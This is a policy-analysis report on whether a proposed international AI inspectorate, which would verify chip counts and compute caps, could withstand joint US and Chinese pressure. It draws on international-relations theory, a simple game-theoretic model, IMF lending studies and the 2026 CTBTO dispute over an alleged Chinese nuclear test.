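# Whether an International AI Inspectorate Could Withstand Joint United States and Chinese Pressure

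## What an AI inspectorate would do and what it would have to withstand

An international inspectorate is a body whose staff check whether states keep an agreement and report what they find. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses checks called safeguards to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work on chemical weapons. Researchers and some officials have proposed a counterpart for artificial intelligence that would check whether states keep to agreed limits on the most advanced systems. The United States and China would be its two strongest members, and they hold most of what it would inspect. Could such a body report honestly if both of them pressured it at once, especially over a third country?

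Inspectorates share a basic structure. Member states sit on a governing board, which instructs the inspectorate, sets its budget and decides how to respond to its reports. A director-general, executive secretary or similar head leads the staff and signs the reports. The work starts with a declaration, in which each state lists what it has and where. Inspectors visit the listed sites, count what is there, copy records, install seals and cameras, and compare the results with the list. The IAEA checks declarations for "correctness" (whether the entries are accurate) and "completeness" (whether anything is missing). Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors have to look for sites the state didn't list.

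The process ends with a finding, the inspectorate's stated conclusion on whether a state has complied. Governments decide separately whether to penalize a violation or ignore it, and people who confuse the finding with that decision often misunderstand what inspectorates achieve.

### What there would be to inspect

Most proposals for inspecting AI start from hardware, because inspectors cannot weigh a model as they weigh uranium. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories and carry serial numbers. Data centres, the buildings that house the chips, can draw as much power as a town and are visible in satellite images. A training run, the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, leaves little trace outside the building, but the number of chips limits how much computation it can do in a given time. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second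 (roughly the rated speed of the H200 from the American company Nvidia), could perform at most 10^20 operations a second. If an agreement capped training runs at 10^25 operations, that site could reach the cap in about 28 hours. Inspectors who counted the chips would know that the state could break the limit, but they would need logs, access to the machines or candid staff to learn whether it had.

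*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary ways to verify those claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. This also matters for political pressure, because a government has more room to press for softer or harsher wording in a judgement about the past use of chips than to dispute a count of them.

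Some of the hardware is in third countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An inspectorate would therefore have to work in states that neither superpower governs but in which both take a close interest.

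### Where the United States and China stand

No AI inspectorate exists, and the United States and China have not agreed to create one. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

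Neither arrangement involves an outside checker. Each government would decide when to alert the other, and the two differ over whether any international body should have a role. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun upheld the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance while welcoming talks with Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

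The Chinese side had fairly specific expectations for the November round. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators. They said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up concrete issues in November. The possible aims it listed were a shared definition of a major risk, rules on which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and a larger voice for other countries. It also raised the question of what should happen to a side that fails to report, which is closer to an inspectorate's work than anything the two governments had announced.

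US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more reserved, describing the exchanges on 10 November as technical-level conversations with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

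The leaders met again for an hour on 19 November, on the margins of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent reported the most definite result, telling CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Reuters account carried by AsiaOne, he described no way of checking that either side keeps to the agreement.

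On 24 November 2026, the commentator Gilad Abiri still described the next round of the US-Chinese AI dialogue as set for that month, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Abiri called the September agreement a good first step but observed that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. No joint statement from a November round had surfaced by early December, and the leaders expected to meet again in the middle of that month at the G20 summit in Miami. Any design for an inspectorate is therefore well ahead of the diplomacy, and so is the published draft of a US-Chinese AI agreement, which is the most detailed text available to test.

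### Five levers

A powerful state can put pressure on an inspectorate in five ways, starting with the choice of its head. Member states elect the head, usually for a fixed term, and a state with enough allies on the governing board can block a candidate, refuse a second term or gather the votes to dismiss the head. Much of the effect comes before any dispute begins. A candidate known for bluntness may never reach the ballot, and a head who wants a second term knows which states' votes are needed to get one.

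Financial pressure is the easiest kind to quantify. International bodies commonly divide their costs among members by a fixed scale, and many base theirs on the United Nations scale. Under the scale that the UN General Assembly adopted for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22 percent of the regular budget and China just over 20 percent, or about 42 percent together. Japan, in third place, owes about 7 percent. If an AI inspectorate copied that scale and the United States alone stopped paying, the remaining members could cover the gap by paying 28 percent more, which would be painful but imaginable. If China stopped as well, the others would have to pay about 72 percent more. The UN system is also slow to punish late payment. A member risks losing its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions. An AI inspectorate might adopt a different scale,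 so the 42 percent is a rough measure of the two countries' combined financial weight, not a budget forecast.

Inspectors also need access, which depends on the host government issuing visas and opening sites. A government that prefers not to refuse outright can delay a visit, limit it to certain rooms or dispute the inspectors' choice of equipment. Most advanced chips are on American and Chinese soil, so the two states could together block most of the inspectorate's work. They do not directly control access to sites in other countries, though they can urge those governments to admit inspectors or encourage them to resist.

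The fourth lever is intelligence, meaning information that governments collect secretly or at great expense. An inspectorate has a small staff and no spies, so to find an undeclared data centre it would probably rely on satellite images, shipping records and tips from member states. A state that supplies tips can withhold information about a friend or send inspectors more material about an enemy than they can handle. Inspectors can compare tips from two rival states, but if both states want the same answer, an inspectorate without its own sources may not notice what is missing.

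The last source of pressure is enforcement, because inspectorates only report their findings and governments decide how to respond. The IAEA's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto, and an AI agreement that used the same route would be subject to the same vetoes. A superpower can also bypass the inspectorate, as US chip restrictions already penalise companies and countries without waiting for an international finding. Both tactics threaten the inspectorate's relevance more than its survival.

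### What counts as withstanding

A body can withstand pressure in one respect and give way in another, so this report compares cases using four tests: whether the body reports its findings honestly, whether its head keeps the post, whether it keeps its access and funding, and whether governments act on its findings.

A finding is honest if it matches what the inspectorate's staff had good reason to believe at the time, even if it later proves wrong. Staff can also honestly report that they cannot tell. Leaving out an awkward measurement or delaying a report until it no longer matters is dishonest, even if the report contains no false verdict.

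The other tests are easier to observe but also easier to misread. A head may keep the post because the inspectorate is strong or because it gave the powerful what they wanted, and funding may stay steady for either reason. Government action is a poor guide to whether a report is honest, because governments have ignored sound reports and could just as well act on a distorted one. If an inspectorate reports truthfully but its head loses the post and governments shelve the report, it has passed the test of honesty and failed two others. It has still put the truth on record, which is valuable for many purposes.

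### Three situations

Under opposed pressure, the two superpowers push the inspectorate towards different findings. Suppose a Chinese company rents a large data centre in Southeast Asia. Washington wants inspectors to find a forbidden training run there, and Beijing wants them to find nothing. The inspectorate will offend at least one of them whatever it reports. But each side has a reason to expose the other's interference, and the inspectorate can look to one for votes and money when the other turns hostile.

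Joint pressure removes that shelter because both superpowers push for the same finding, usually about a third country. They might, for example, want inspectors to declare on thin evidence that a middle-sized state has broken a limit on training runs, or to clear a state whose cooperation both need. Realists, who expect international bodies to follow the interests of their strongest members, would predict that the inspectorate gives way, while institutionalists, who think such bodies can acquire some independence, would predict at least partial resistance.

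Joint pressure is conceivable despite the two governments' rivalry. In the same week in September that they agreed on the AI dialogue, both said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen, with disputes over chips unresolved, Trump again spoke of a shared interest in keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). A common position on a third country falls short of pressing inspectors to reach a particular finding, but it shows that the two governments can cooperate on other issues while competing over AI.

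Mutual silence is a form of joint pressure in which each superpower wants the inspectorate to overlook the other's breaches as well as its own. For instance, each might run training computations above the agreed cap, know that the other is doing the same, and prefer that inspectors visit neither site. No state would be accused, so none would protest, and the governments with the best information would have the least reason to share it. The incident channel agreed in September already allows similar silence on a small scale, since an alert goes out only if the government with the problem chooses to send one.

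## Realist and institutionalist predictions, and a model that separates them

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether international bodies can do anything that their strongest members would not have done anyway. Most of that argument concerned peace, trade and lending rather than inspection, so applying each side's views to an inspectorate requires some extrapolation.

### The realist case

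Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, made the sceptical case from five assumptions: no government stands above states, every state has some capacity to hurt others, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He concluded that states fear one another, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals. He defined institutions as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and argued that the strongest states create and shape them to keep or enlarge their share of power. Institutions therefore "largely mirror the distribution of power". For example, he credited the balance of power in Europe, rather than NATO itself, with keeping the continent stable during the Cold War.

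Realists accept that rivals sometimes cooperate. Mearsheimer argued that two worries hold cooperation back: that the other side will gain more from a deal, and that it will cheat. As examples of states cooperating anyway, he cited the arms control agreements between the Cold War superpowers and the joint action by Germany and the Soviet Union against Poland in 1939. The second case is the uncomfortable precedent for an inspectorate, because it shows that two powers can distrust each other deeply and still agree about a third country. The theory that Washington and Moscow colluded to keep nuclear weapons from other states uses the same reasoning.

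Mearsheimer said little about how a powerful state gets its way inside a body whose formal rules give everyone a voice. Randall Stone, a political scientist who studied the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, proposed a mechanism. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) summarizes his view that formal rules, which embody procedures members accept by consensus, operate alongside informal rules, which give powerful countries exceptional access. The United States leaves the formal rules alone most of the time, but it may "assume temporary control" when something urgent is at stake, a phrase of Stone's quoted in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics* (Copelovitch and Powers, 2021). Other members know this and stay, presumably because the body is useful to them the rest of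 the time.

Stone's version is harder to refute than Mearsheimer's because it is compatible with years of apparent independence. An inspectorate could publish many unwelcome reports on small matters and still give way on an important one.

Scholars disagree about where this informal power comes from. Stone treats a strong state's ability to act outside the organisation as a source of leverage inside it. Copelovitch and Powers think this ability limits what the United States can demand at the IMF, because other members often worry that it has not used up its own options before asking the Fund to step in. The same dispute could arise over AI. The United States might threaten a country with chip restrictions if inspectors cleared it, and other members might answer that the United States was free to impose them but should not involve the inspectors.

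### The replies

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, accepted much of Mearsheimer's starting point, including that states are self-interested and that no higher authority enforces their agreements. They then asked why, if institutions have no effect, governments commit money and reputation to them. Their explanation centres on information. Realists advise states to assume the worst because they cannot know what others intend, and a body that supplies reliable information lets states give up some of that burdensome caution. Institutions can also make promises more credible and give states an obvious point to converge on when several deals would be acceptable. Keohane and Martin argued that institutions matter "in conjunction with power realities" rather than overriding them, so the size of the effect varies with what powerful states want.

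The argument implies that a superpower would harm its own interests by overruling an inspectorate. Suppose Washington wants its allies to join sanctions against a country with a hidden data centre. The allies may believe a report from inspectors where they would doubt an American statement, but not once they learn that Washington dictated the report. This protects the inspectorate only while the superpower needs to convince other countries. Keohane and Martin conceded, as an obvious point, that institutions will not matter when only two states exist and their interests conflict perfectly. They did not discuss the opposite case, in which two dominant states want the same thing and a third country suffers for it.

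Barnett and Finnemore (1999) gave a different reply in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*. They thought that realists and institutionalists both wrongly treated international bodies as tools that states use. Drawing on the German sociologist Max Weber, they argued that the staff have power of their own. Part of it is what Weber called rational-legal authority, the deference that people give to officials who apply impersonal rules. The rest comes from expertise and information that others lack. They observed that staff are most powerful when they seem to exercise no power, which is why UN peacekeeping officials work hard not to look like the instrument of any great power.

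Devotion to rules can also do harm. Barnett and Finnemore warned that bureaucracies can become so absorbed in their procedures that they lose sight of their purpose. An AI inspectorate with that failing might carefully count every declared chip and never ask about an undeclared building nearby.

Christensen and Yesilkagit (2018), in *International public administrations*, doubted that rational-legal authority explains much. They asked whether an organisation simply has this authority or must earn it, and why international bodies differ so much in influence if being a bureaucracy is enough to give them authority. They also distinguished an organisation's formal autonomy from its autonomy in practice, and cited research on the World Trade Organization's secretariat, which gained considerable influence under a limited formal mandate as its staff built up experience and expertise. A new AI inspectorate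 would start with the powers in its statute but without that accumulated standing.

Principal-agent theory, borrowed from economics, offers a way to compare these positions. A principal delegates a task to an agent, whom it can reward or punish. A patient, for example, goes to a doctor because the doctor knows more, so the patient cannot fully check the doctor's work. Agents have their own aims and monitoring them takes resources, so they always keep some freedom. Copelovitch (2008), in *Master or Servant?*, argues that they should have more freedom when the principal cares too little about a decision to monitor it closely, and when the principal is a group of states whose disagreements the agent can exploit.

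The claim about divided principals is the theoretical basis for expecting opposed pressure to be safer than joint pressure. Barnett and Finnemore objected that the theory needs an account of what the agent wants, and that neither realists nor institutionalists have grounds for giving one. Economists who assume that bureaucrats want bigger budgets are partly guessing. It seems reasonable to assume that an inspectorate's staff want to report what the evidence supports, keep their jobs and preserve the inspectorate. Under pressure, the first aim conflicts with the other two, and the theory does not determine which the staff will put first.

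### What each would expect of an inspectorate

The table applies these positions to the three situations. The entries are extrapolations.

| Position | Opposed pressure | Joint pressure | Mutual silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realists | The stronger superpower prevails, or the report commits itself to little | The inspectorate gives way | Inspectors never look |
| Stone's informal control | Normal procedure holds until one superpower treats the case as urgent | Normal procedure gives way, since no strong member defends it | Both superpowers use their access to keep the subject off the agenda |
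| Institutionalists | An honest report, which each side can use to check the other's claims | Partial resistance, while other states' trust is still worth having | Little resistance, since no powerful state wants the information |
| Barnett and Finnemore's bureaucratic authority | An honest report | An honest report, perhaps at a high price to the staff | Staff ask to inspect and record each refusal |
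| Principal-agent theorists | Wide freedom for the staff | Narrow freedom | Very narrow freedom, since both superpowers care intensely |

The positions differ in what they predict under joint pressure, so a case in which the superpowers disagreed cannot settle the argument, however bravely the inspectors behaved. If inspectors reported honestly while the United States and China pressed them in opposite directions, the result would fit almost every row. Even a realist could accept it, by saying that the two pressures had cancelled each other out.

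Keohane and Martin acknowledged that such tests are hard because institutions almost never vary while everything else stays constant. They suggested looking for times when conditions changed quickly and the institution did not. For inspectorates, the closest thing to an experiment is a single body that kept much the same staff and rules while facing superpowers that agreed about one country and disagreed about another.

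### Why obedience proves little

If an inspectorate defied both superpowers over something they cared about, that would be strong evidence of its independence, but never defying them would be weak evidence either way, because its staff may have agreed with the two governments or been afraid of them.

The IMF shows how hard it is to tell whether an institution's staff act independently or defer to its member states. The staff negotiate each loan and propose it to the executive board, where member states decide. Copelovitch quotes the political scientist Erica Gould, who counted only a few instances in the Fund's history in which the board rejected or even modified a proposed loan with conditions. This record might mean that the staff control lending, since the board cannot approve a loan that nobody has proposed. It would look the same if the staff proposed only what the board would accept.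 Copelovitch describes them as working with the board's vote in mind, and cites Lisa Martin's observation that staff who expect a bad outcome can decline to bring the proposal forward.

Malis and colleagues built a formal model in which this kind of anticipation arises without anyone giving an order. An international agency recommends development projects to one dominant state and a group of other members. Each project has some value for development and may also have political value for the dominant state. The agency cares about neither and wants only to get projects approved, yet it behaves as if it cared about both. It recommends some poor projects that the agency would otherwise have rejected because the dominant state likes them, and some excellent ones that do nothing for the dominant state. Greater expertise reduces this distortion, because the other members then trust the agency's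 assessments enough to approve good projects.

Professional pride probably matters more to inspectors than to the lenders in the model. But an inspectorate head who needs votes for a second term has a similar incentive to guess what the governing board will tolerate. A historical case is therefore informative only if the evidence supported a different conclusion from the one the superpowers wanted, and if enough internal material has since become public to show what the staff thought.

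### A model of overruling

A small model shows when rivalry between the superpowers protects a finding and when it makes no difference. The model places findings on a line from 0 (innocent) to 10 (guilty). A superpower loses one point for every step between the finding on record and the one it prefers. It can overrule the finding by forcing a different one onto the record, but it then loses c points, which represent the credibility, votes and cooperation it gives up. If both superpowers overrule together, each loses c points. If a superpower would gain exactly c points from the new finding, it leaves the report alone. All the numbers are illustrative.

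Take the rented data centre in Southeast Asia, with the two governments pushing in opposite directions. Beijing prefers a finding of 2, Washington prefers 8, and the inspectors report 5. If both must agree to overrule, the report stands at any c, even zero. Every step towards 2 costs Washington a point and every step towards 8 costs Beijing one, so they have no replacement to agree on. If either can overrule alone, Washington can replace the 5 with an 8 and gain 3 points, and Beijing can gain 3 by moving it to 2. The report then stands only if c is at least 3. (This assumes that whoever overrules has the last word.)

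In the next case, Beijing and Washington press together against a third country. Beijing prefers a report of 8 and Washington prefers 9, but the inspectors report 3, which the evidence supports. Replacing the 3 with an 8 cuts Beijing's loss from 5 to 0 and Washington's from 6 to 1, a gain of 5 for each. If both must agree to the change, the report survives only if c is at least 5. They would find it harder to agree on 9, since Beijing would gain only 4. If either can act alone, Washington can change the report to 9 and gain 6, so c must be at least 6.

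These two cases differ in the direction of the pressure, but the report is also further from what the superpowers want in the joint case. The last row of the table removes the second difference by keeping the report at 3 and Washington at 9 and changing only Beijing's preference.

| Beijing prefers | Washington prefers | Report | Stands if overruling needs both | Stands if either can overrule alone |
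|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 | at any c | if c is at least 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 | if c is at least 5 | if c is at least 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | at any c | if c is at least 6 |

If overruling the report requires both superpowers, the cost c needed to protect it rises from 0 to 5 when Beijing's position moves from 2 to 8. If Washington can act alone, Beijing's position has no effect. Rivalry therefore protects an inspectorate only where overruling requires both superpowers. Otherwise, whether the report stands depends on c.

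Rivalry can even narrow the range of findings that inspectors can issue without being overruled. Suppose that either superpower can overrule alone and c is 3. Only a finding of exactly 5 survives opposed pressure with preferences of 2 and 8, whereas anything from 6 to 10 survives joint pressure with preferences of 8 and 9. That wider range still excludes 3, the finding that the evidence supports.

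Most of the five levers work to some degree when one superpower uses them alone. Money is an intermediate case, since the remaining members could probably cover one superpower's default but would struggle to cover both. The model in which pressure succeeds only if both superpowers apply it fits best where the governing board votes, for example on dismissing the head, and neither superpower can win without the other's allies. Which decisions work that way depends partly on who drafts the statute. Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, found that international bodies are less likely to give states vetoes and other formal means of control when officials from existing organisations helped design them.

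The model also shows how staff can yield to pressure without any visible conflict. In the joint case, where overruling needs both superpowers, they would overrule a report of 3 if the cost c is 2. Staff who foresee this can publish a 6 instead, because replacing a 6 with an 8 gains each superpower only 2 points, which does not exceed the cost. The report stands and relations look harmonious, but the finding is three steps away from the evidence. Under opposed pressure, if either superpower can act alone at the same cost, no report is safe, because none lies within two steps of both 2 and 8. At least one superpower will attack whatever the staff publish. Public attacks on an inspectorate may therefore mean only that the superpowers disagree, and an absence of attacks may mean that they agree.

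### When an official tells two states the truth

The inspectorate's main asset is that it knows something the two governments do not. The discussion so far has left this out by treating a finding as a number that any sufficiently powerful actor can replace. Johns (2007) models such knowledge formally in *A Servant of Two Masters*. In the model, an international official has private information about how policies turn into outcomes and sends a public message about it to two policymakers, who then bargain over what to do. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk because sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. The policymakers have reason to believe it only to the extent that the official has no motive to mislead them.

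Johns found that the official's willingness to send an informative message depends heavily on the two policymakers' bargaining power, as does the kind of official they should want. Moderate officials serve them best when both must abide by whatever bargain they reach, but a biased official can be better if at least one policymaker can abandon the negotiations and act alone. Johns illustrated the results with the UN weapons inspections in Iraq between 1991 and 2003.

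An example much simpler than Johns's own model shows one way a biased official could be preferable. Suppose the official knows that the evidence warrants a restriction of strength 5. Beijing wants 2 less than the right strength, whatever that is, and Washington wants 2 more. If both must accept the bargain, they split the difference and adopt whatever figure the official reports. A neutral official, who wants the restriction that the evidence warrants, reports 5 and gets 5. A more hawkish official, who wants 1 more than that, is tempted to report 6, and the two governments will discount the report accordingly.

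If Washington gains the option of walking away, its bargaining position improves, and the two governments settle one step above whatever the official reports. The neutral official now has a reason to lie and report 4, so that the outcome will be 5. The hawkish official, who wants 6, can get it by truthfully reporting 5.

Governments tend to look for a neutral head for an inspectorate, which makes sense if neither superpower can act without the other. But the United States can act alone over AI by restricting chips, so a scrupulously neutral head might be tempted to understate a violation to restrain Washington. That would be dishonest by this report's standard, even if the motive were admirable.

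The model is less reassuring about joint pressure. In the model, the official's message matters because two states with different aims use it to decide what to do. If both have already settled on a verdict against a third country, no message will change their policy. The inspectors could then influence only everyone else, and whether that audience could penalize the superpowers for ignoring the inspectors is again a question about c.

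### A test on IMF loans

Copelovitch used IMF data to test whether disagreement among powerful members gives the staff more freedom. The study treated the Fund's five largest shareholders at the time, the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France, as the principal. Together they held about 39 percent of the votes. The data covered 197 short-term loans to 47 middle-income countries between 1984 and 2003. The loans ranged from about 7 million of the Fund's accounting units for Belize in 1984 to almost 23 billion for Brazil in 2002.

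Copelovitch identified three possible effects of disagreement. It might cause conflict on the board, where reluctant governments would consent only to a smaller loan on stricter terms. For example, the United States and the European shareholders had divided over Mexico in 1995, and Japan had been keener than the rest to help Thailand in 1997. Disagreement might instead lead to vote-trading, also called logrolling, in which each government supports the others' favourite borrowers in return for later support for its own, which would produce larger loans with fewer conditions. Or it might leave the staff freer to follow their own judgement.

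To separate these possibilities, Copelovitch measured how much the five countries cared about a borrower and how unevenly that interest was spread among them. The financial measure was the amount each country's banks had lent to the borrower, and the political measure was how closely the borrower's votes in the UN General Assembly matched each country's. The spread was the standard deviation divided by the mean, expressed as a percentage. It was zero if the banks of all five countries had lent the same amount, and about 224 if one country's banks had made all the loans. Copelovitch then related these measures to the size of each loan, relative to the borrower's quota at the Fund, and to the number of conditions attached, controlling for debt, growth and other economic circumstances.

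Loans were smaller when bank lending was unevenly spread among the five countries, as would be expected from conflict, and larger when political ties were unevenly spread, as would be expected from vote-trading. Both effects appeared only when the five countries together had a strong interest in the borrower. When that interest was below the median, neither effect was significant, and Copelovitch inferred that the staff had more freedom in those cases. Disagreement had less effect on the terms of the loans than on their size, and no significant effect on the total number of conditions.

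On this evidence, disagreement among powerful states seems to free the staff only when those states do not care very much about the issue. When they do care, they fight or bargain with each other, and the staff's judgement counts for less. The United States and China both care intensely about advanced AI, so opposing pressure from them may protect an AI inspectorate less than principal-agent theory first suggests.

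The evidence has weaknesses. Copelovitch inferred staff freedom from the lack of a significant effect, which could also reflect noisy data, rather than observing it directly. The five shareholders were allies with long practice in trading favours, unlike the United States and China. A board can also compromise more easily on a loan than on a finding, because it can lend a smaller amount, whereas it can soften a finding's wording but must still decide whether the state broke the rules.

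In a 2021 paper, Copelovitch and Powers cast doubt on UN voting as a measure of closeness to the United States. They found almost no simple correlation between a borrower's voting distance from the United States and either the size of its loan (−0.07) or the strictness of its conditions (−0.03). When they measured closeness by shared treaties or shared membership of international organisations instead, some of the usual results reversed. The 2008 vote-trading result looks less reliable than the result on bank lending because it used UN voting.

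Copelovitch and Powers mainly concluded that the evidence for United States control of the IMF is mixed, and that the influence they did find depended on whether the United States shared interests with the other large shareholders. A simple average of a borrower's closeness to all five large shareholders often explained lending as well as its closeness to the United States alone did. If inspectorates resemble the IMF in this respect, a single superpower is less dangerous to them than its reputation suggests, and two that agree are more dangerous.

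Vote-trading also shows how rivalry could produce mutual silence. Suppose the inspectorate files two reports, one on each superpower, and each finding is a 7. Each superpower wants the finding on itself at 0 and its rival's at 7, and loses two points for each step its own finding is from 0 but only one for each step its rival's is from 7. If overruling needs both governments and they take the reports one at a time, both findings stand at any c. But if they trade votes and set both findings to 0, each gains 14 points on its own report, loses 7 on its rival's and loses c twice. The reports then survive only if c is at least 3.5. Below that, requiring both governments to agree no longer protects the inspectors, even though the two dislike and distrust each other as much as before.

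### Where the model fails

The model treats each superpower as a single actor with one preferred finding. Johnson points out that governments often do not know what they want, cannot agree on it, or tell the public they want something else. In autumn 2026, for example, the US Treasury secretary sounded keener on AI talks with China than the White House science office did. An inspectorate under pressure from one ministry may find support in another. It may also face a demand that the country's leader does not know about.

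The model also describes a single moment, so it leaves out changes in American and Chinese preferences and how staff anticipate them. An inspection can take months, and in that time an election or a trade deal may turn opposed pressure into joint pressure. Staff who sense a change coming can hurry a report or delay it.

The larger problem is that c, the penalty for overruling a report, is not fixed. It can differ between the two superpowers, and it probably falls with use, since a government that has already forced two findings has less credibility left to lose on a third. It also depends on what the other superpower does. Suppose c is 6 for Washington when Beijing stands ready to denounce it, but only 4 when Beijing is an accomplice. In the joint case where both must agree, a report of 3 needs a c of at least 5. The report would survive if c stayed at 6, but it falls because c drops to 4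 when the two act together. Joint pressure can therefore hurt an inspectorate in two ways, by giving the superpowers a finding they can agree on and by removing the critic who would have kept c high. Reputation, professional staff and outside scrutiny might offset some of the drop in c.

There may be a limit to how high c can go. In the model by Malis and colleagues, a more expert agency depends less on the dominant state and serves that state's political interests less. Past a certain point, the dominant state does better by leaving. An inspectorate with a c of 6 would be safe in every row of the table above, but the table assumes that both superpowers remain members. Washington or Beijing might refuse to join a body that it could never overrule, or might leave after the first damaging finding and take its chips out of the inspectors' reach.

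## When the superpowers disagree: three inspectorates under pressure

If the model is right, rivalry between superpowers protects a finding only when neither can overrule it alone. Some forms of pressure let one superpower do that and others don't, and cases in which Washington and Beijing wanted different things help to show which are which. The most recent case began with a tremor in the desert of western China.

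### An alleged nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It has 188 signatories but enters into force only when 44 listed states have all ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States and China. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, therefore operates provisionally. It runs more than 300 stations and laboratories that pick up tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

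On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

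Both governments had a strong interest in the answer. In October 2025 Trump had announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and proof of a Chinese test would have strengthened the case for doing so. Beijing called the charge a pretext.

Robert Floyd, the Australian who heads the CTBTO, responded on the day of DiNanno's speech. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) wrote that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. He said that on 22 June 2020 it had picked up nothing "consistent with" a nuclear weapon test, and that a closer look at the data later had not changed that finding. He added that the treaty provides ways to deal with smaller explosions, but only once it is in force.

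If the network cannot reliably identify an explosion of less than 500 tonnes, its failure to find one is only weak evidence that China did not set off something smaller. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of an 11 February interview, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, does not mention this threshold. He repeats Floyd's sentence about 22 June almost word for word and concludes that it "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless.

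The State Department had told NPR that more information would come soon (Michigan Public, 2026), and on 17 February Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw responded with data at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He gave a time of 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and a magnitude of 2.75 for a signal that a station in Kazakhstan had picked up. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion" (quoted in OPB, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

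In another statement that day, Floyd said the network had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said the network's recordings alone could not show what had caused them.

### Did Floyd change the finding?

Floyd's two statements are hard to reconcile. On 6 February he reported nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but eleven days later he reported two events whose cause he could not determine, which meant a test was possible after all. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found the change unexplained and suspected that the Americans and the CTBTO's staff had been in contact, because Floyd spoke on the same day as Yeaw.

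The omission may have been innocent. The accusation of 6 February gave a date but apparently no time, and an analyst searching a whole day of worldwide recordings for something that looks like a nuclear test may pass over a tremor of magnitude 2.75. The statement of 17 February, by contrast, opens with "At the specific time of 9:18am UTC". Floyd may also have used "consistent with" in a technical sense that applies only above the threshold. Either way, the earlier statement left readers thinking that the network had recorded nothing of interest. Leaving out the two tremors would have been dishonest only if the staff knew about them, and nothing public shows that they did.

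If American pressure did prompt the correction, it brought the CTBTO's position closer to the evidence. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR examined the signal independently and announced on 19 February that it could "not confirm or refute" the allegation. Liang reported that NORSAR saw a pattern that both explosions and small earthquakes can produce, especially when only one good station records the earthquakes. In this case, a superpower with a grievance gave the inspectorate a precise tip that its staff could check, as the institutionalists would hope.

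The later evidence has not settled the matter. The State Department puts the apparent yield at about 10 tonnes of TNT. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, calculates that the actual yield might have been 200 to 400 tonnes if the blast was decoupled, since decoupling in rock can reduce the observed yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The paper treats the double signal as further grounds for suspicion, interpreting it as a blast followed 12 seconds later by the collapse of the cavity.

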